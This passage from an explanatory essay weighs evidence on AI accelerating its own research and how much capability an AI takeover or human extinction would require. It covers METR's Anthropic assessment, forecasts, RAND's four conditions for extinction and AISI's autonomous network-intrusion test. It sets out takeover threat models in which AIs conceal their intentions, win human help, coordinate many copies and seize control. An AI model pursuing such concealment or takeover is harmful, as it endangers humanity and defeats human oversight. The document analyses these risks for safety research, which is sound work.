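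Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. For the loop to sustain itself, research productivity would have had to rise by 15 percent for each point, or about ninefold between the two models. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their own work, or 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely an exaggeration. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

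### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. If a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, it could choose those experiments much better with a thousand times as many researchers, but it could still run only 100 a month.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for computation, using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek that cover 2014 to 2024. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if one input can largely replace the other and below 1 if a shortage of either holds back the whole effort.

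Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data, depending on whether they counted raw computation or experiments at nearly full scale. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee. That implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so researchers and chips are good substitutes. But leading models grew so fast that the cost of a nearly full-scale experiment rose faster than pay. When they counted those experiments, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

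The data are too poor to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computation was always a third of its training computation. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent.

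The answer depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers already use scaling laws to make such predictions, and AI might learn to make better ones. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

New software may also need more hardware before it is useful. The transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training computation. With 100 units of computation, raising software quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising software quality again to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

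Long training runs are another possible obstacle. They can take three months or more, which would limit the pace of improvement if each generation of AI had to finish training before it could design the next. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

### Filling gaps and extending the frontier

Dettmers argues that a superintelligence would fill gaps in what people can already do but would not extend the frontier. On this view, self-improvement would bring useful but incremental gains, because rising costs would prevent runaway growth.

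Cunningham and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this result. Suppose two processes each take half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some individual improvements, such as using chips' idle capacity, also have low limits.

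AI's early contributions fit Dettmers's description. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. But the mathematical proofs of late 2026 show that AI can extend the frontier in at least one subject. Mathematicians need far fewer expensive experiments than AI researchers do, so the proofs are strong evidence against a general claim about the limits of AI's creativity but only weak evidence against the claim that resources will hold back AI research.

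### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

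METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

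The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

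Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the evidence about training computation. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) The missing computation evidence and bottleneck analysis would do the most to settle whether software can outrun hardware.

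METR did disclose when redactions affected its conclusions. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, working from the private version of the same report, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The most important challenge to the 80 percent figure concerns chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computation for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

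(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computation)⁰·⁴⁵

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after allowing for the extra computation. This conclusion relies on an assumption about how much extra computation Anthropic gave its researchers. It does not contradict METR's statement about training computation, because the computation used for experiments is a separate quantity.

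METR's findings are therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't show that it would keep doing so with a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year over the same period. The findings also come mostly from tasks with clear goals and checkable results. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to take off first on tasks of this kind, such as programming and mathematics, than across everything people do.

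### How soon AI might automate its own research

Forecasters did not expect AI to speed up research so soon. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8 percent. METR's report does not show that growth has tripled, but a doubling by 2026 makes both figures look low.

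The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

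METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November 2026. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods give later dates. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

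If Tadepalli is right about research computation, the figure of 1.7 is too high and the dates that depend on it are too early. The group's forecasts have also erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the speed the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The group's later models then predicted slower progress for 2026 than actually occurred.

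In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a much later median date of 2040 for full automation. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2040 may reflect different milestones, since a company could automate AI research long before machines did every other job. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

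## How much capability human extinction would require

According to the ceiling argument, AI will level off before it could cause human extinction. This conclusion requires showing that AI's limits lie below the level at which it could kill everyone. Writers on the limits of AI often skip this step, and among those who name a dangerous level, estimates differ by a factor of billions.

This dispute is about what AI could do. Whether an AI would ever try to kill people, or somebody would tell it to, is a separate question, because an AI might have the ability and never use it.

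### The levels that different authors assume

Stiefel and Coggan set the highest level, three times the intelligence of all eight billion people combined, and conclude from the energy this would need that an AI takeover is highly unlikely any time soon. But they define superintelligence much more loosely, as any machine significantly more intelligent than humans, possibly one able to control people through manipulation, better planning or force. They don't explain why a machine would have to be more intelligent than everyone on Earth combined to control people, when governments rule populations without being more intelligent than all their people combined.

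Yudkowsky and Soares think that a strong advantage in one or two respects may be enough to cause human extinction. They give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no better than those of the people they conquered. Their conquest shows that a small group can take control of a large population, but the conquistadors also had many thousands of local allies, and European diseases killed much of the population. The conquistadors also did not wipe out the peoples of Mexico, who have millions of living descendants.

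The claim also depends on which abilities are meant. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for some eighty years and at chess for about twenty, without endangering anyone. The claim is more plausible for abilities that bring power over others, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

Byrnes thinks that one or a few AIs as good at original science as John von Neumann could probably devise and carry out a catastrophically destructive plan. He thinks they would be dangerous even if other people had stronger AIs, because he doubts that those people would use them to protect everyone, though in principle they could. He points out that governments have not managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous, despite employing many capable people. The catastrophes he has in mind would not necessarily kill everyone, however.

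Karnofsky imagines AIs that can do anything a person working remotely can do, but no better than a highly skilled person. He argues that enough of them working together could defeat humanity. For comparison, he asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled people on another planet, comparable in number to humanity and growing rapidly, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

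The table converts these levels into computation, using Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one brain. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, which together can do about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

| Author | Level assumed | Computation needed | Compared with all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan | Three times the intelligence of eight billion people | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 1,200 times as much |
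| Karnofsky | 300 million to 8 billion human-level AIs | 3 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 15 to 400 times as much |
| Byrnes | One or a few AIs with von Neumann's scientific ability | A few times 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Less than a millionth |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Strong superiority in one or two respects | No figure | |

A shortage of chips or electricity could keep AI below the first level for decades and still leave it far above the third. If Byrnes is right, the world has had enough hardware for years and has lacked only the software.

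### How many copies a developer could run

Karnofsky bases his numbers on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that a developer trains the first human-level AI in about 2036 with 10³⁰ FLOP, and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. The computation used in training could then run the model for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

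or about 317 million years. That is enough to run 317 million copies for a year each, about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Google. If training took a year, the developer could run them all at once on the same chips the following year.

A developer that rented its chips might have no money left to run the model after training it. Karnofsky replies that a model this valuable would quickly attract as much new money as the training cost, and that other developers would soon be able to afford both training and running one.

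He chose his figures for a scenario in which human-level AI arrives fairly early. The next table repeats the calculation with figures from 2025 and 2026. It assumes that a human-level copy needs either Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and that chips run at their full rated speed. The last row uses a price instead. In a security test in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, or about $10.91 an hour (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

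| Resource | Needed for each copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run: 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 317 million |
| Largest training runs of 2025: 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 32,000 |
| The same runs | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3,200 |
| Training run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030: 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6.3 million |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.7 million |
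| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20 million |
| OpenAI's expected spending on computing in 2026: $50 billion | $10.91 an hour | 520,000 |

Applied to the training runs of 2025, Karnofsky's method gives thousands or tens of thousands of copies, far too few to rival humanity. A company's whole stock of chips is much larger than one training run requires, so it can run many more. Running 300 million copies for a year at GPT-6.2 Astra's price would cost about $29 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's economic output. But that price includes OpenAI's profit margin, and a copy running around the clock works nearly five times as many hours a year as an employee.

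Actual models give a further check. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the finished model, so the computation used to train a model can produce about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever the model's size. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is 96 trillion tokens. That is enough for about 770,000 years of skilled work, at 250 days a year, if a day's work takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues assume, or 32,000 years if it takes 12 million, as in one of the energy estimates above.

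At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, reaching Karnofsky's level of 300 million copies would take 15 times as many chips as the world had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be large enough in about three years, and could run eight billion copies in six and a half. Slower growth would delay both dates, while more efficient software would bring them forward. These calculations only count copies, and don't show that today's models can do everything a remote worker can. On the Remote Labor Index, even Claude Fable 5.2 failed at more than half of the projects.

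Many copies of one model also lack the variety of a large human population. They tend to make the same mistakes, so a trick that fools one copy may fool them all. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, imagined up to five companies each running a million copies of a few top models. He said about ten minds would then decide almost everything.

Whether those minds would cooperate is uncertain. Karnofsky assumes they would, and thinks AIs developed in similar ways are reasonably likely to have more in common with one another than with people. But if their goals differed even slightly, they might compete, and people could take advantage of that.

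### The cost of breaking into a network

Karnofsky's argument relies on AIs being as good as skilled people at work done through a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured one such skill, breaking into computer networks, which writers on AI takeover often assume AIs will have. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Earlier test networks contained a weakness planted for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no planted weakness.

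AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed attempts, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April 2026, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much smaller and weakly defended network.

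The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had earlier said that its test networks had no active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out.

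The result is still strong evidence that money is not much of an obstacle to this kind of hacking. A million dollars pays for almost 6,000 attempts at $168 each. Defenders can buy the same work at the same price and repair the weaknesses it finds, so cheap hacking does not necessarily favour attackers. Controlling a company's network is also very far from controlling the physical world.

### RAND's study of extinction

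The best-known argument that human extinction would require a high level of capability comes from RAND, an American research organisation famous for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. In 2025 his team of three set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They considered whether AI could cause extinction if it tried, not whether it would try. They excluded scenarios that destroyed civilisation but left some people alive.

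The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. By this reasoning, an AI capable of causing by far the worst catastrophe in history could still be far from capable of causing extinction.

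Vermeer's team also identified four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people once society began to collapse

The objective is a motive, which a person could supply. The other three conditions are abilities, and none obviously requires intelligence greater than all humanity's. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps without intending to.

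The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the team had misjudged how much capability an AI would need. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory, but show enough strength to make people stop resisting. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, before the country surrendered. An AI that took control of the world this way could later cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also objects that RAND's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three dangers they had studied.

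The reply makes a good case that an AI would not have to kill everyone in one attempt. But the Dutch surrendered to a state with millions of soldiers, and most Dutch people could expect to survive the occupation. People who expected to die either way would have much less reason to surrender, although an AI might conceal what it intended. Taking control of every country at once would also be much harder than defeating one small country. The Observatory shows that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, but it gives no estimate of how capable an AI would have to be to take control.

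### Whether AI could manage without people

AI depends on people to run power stations, mine metals and replace worn-out chips. An AI that wanted to keep pursuing its goals for a long time would therefore have a strong reason not to wipe out humanity until machines could do this work. Byrnes argues that whether AI could manage without people depends partly on how much hardware each AI needs.

He imagines a world without people, with only one AI server, a solar panel and a remote-controlled robot left. The robot builds a second robot from salvaged car parts, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling. He finds this plausible if a single gaming chip can run a human-level AI. If each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it, he says, the scenario would no longer be plausible.

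The arithmetic supports him. An RTX 4090, the gaming chip he has in mind, draws up to 450 watts, which about 11 square metres of solar panels could supply, averaged over day and night. A robot that needed 10,000 of these chips would draw 4.5 million watts and need about 11 hectares of panels. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could run roughly 20 million AIs that each needed one H100, but only 2,000 that each needed 10,000 H100s, which is too few to keep the world's mines, power stations and chip factories going, however clever they were.

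Replacing the chips would be harder than building simple robots. Chip factories rely on specialised machines and very pure chemicals from thousands of suppliers. An AI could run on existing chips for some years, but it would have to rebuild much of that industry before the chips wore out. Dettmers's doubts about robots matter most here, because if robots remain expensive and clumsy, AI will still need people even if it surpasses them at everything done on a computer.

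Byrnes disagrees with people who go further and argue that even an all-powerful AI would keep humans as workers because human brains are so efficient. By Carlsmith's central estimate, running the equivalent of a brain on current chips takes 100 to 1,000 watts. A human body uses about 100, so people's energy advantage is small and would disappear if chips or software improved much.

An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI cares about its own future and understands what it needs. It would not stop an AI that miscalculated, or one acting for a person who did not care what happened afterwards. Vermeer's fourth condition still applies to such an AI, because society might collapse and disable the AI while many people were still alive.

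### Events that no intelligence could predict

AI Impacts argues that chaotic systems make it impossible for any planner, however intelligent, to foresee everyone's moves the way masterminds do in many fictional plots. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially until they change the outcome.

For example, suppose that any error in predicting the position of a pinball bouncing between round pins grows fivefold at each bounce. If someone knows the ball's starting position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the error passes a centimetre after six bounces, and the prediction is useless. Knowing the starting position to within the width of an atom, 10,000 times more precisely, adds only about six more bounces. Extra computing power can't extend the prediction beyond that, because the missing information is the ball's exact starting position.

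Weather is chaotic too, so nobody can forecast a particular storm months ahead. Wars and politics probably have chaotic elements, since an accident or one person's decision can change their course. An AI with a long secret plan would run into events it had not foreseen, and some might expose it. That makes Vermeer's third condition, staying hidden for long enough, harder to meet.

But an agent doesn't have to predict events that it can respond to. A good pinball player keeps the ball in play by watching it and reacting, without knowing where it will be in twelve bounces. A fast AI with many copies could watch many places at once and constantly revise its plans. Chaos also limits what the people opposing it can predict. The limit on prediction is a good reason to doubt elaborate plans that have to work exactly as designed, but generals have won wars despite the same limit.

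### Whether a takeover could be sudden

Cannell accepts that AI can surpass people, but thinks physical limits make a sudden takeover less likely. He was responding to a scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own program, becomes many orders of magnitude more capable on existing hardware, and overpowers humanity with new technology. Cannell thinks neither software nor present chip technology has nearly that much room for improvement, so an AI would have to grow by getting more chips and electricity, as companies do now. If Forethought is right that software could improve by twelve orders of magnitude, Cannell is wrong about software, but that estimate is very uncertain.

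Cannell also reasons, much as Stiefel and Coggan do, that an AI able to overpower humanity must almost by definition be more intelligent than humanity, and must therefore use a great deal of computation and energy. His critics replied that this requirement would not protect anyone for long, because an AI could be the size of a factory and have its own power station, so its energy efficiency would matter little.

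In 2023, Cannell estimated that a one-gigawatt power station could supply a data centre with about a million graphics chips. Nobody could build one at the time, because it would cost more than $100 billion and Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 of its best chips a year. He also doubted that even 100,000 copies of a hypothetical GPT-5, which such a data centre might produce, could overpower humanity.

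He seems to have been right about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 without any such result. But the hardware arrived quickly. Colossus 2 was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, just over three years after he wrote.

People can see a data centre of that size being built, so growth through hardware would give them more warning than a sudden change in software, but they may not treat it as a warning. In Karnofsky's scenario, companies build nearly all the hardware themselves because AI is profitable, and the AIs cause little trouble while their numbers grow. Cannell himself expects machines eventually to match a human brain on about 10 watts. A one-gigawatt power station could then run 100 million of them, about a third of the number in Karnofsky's example.
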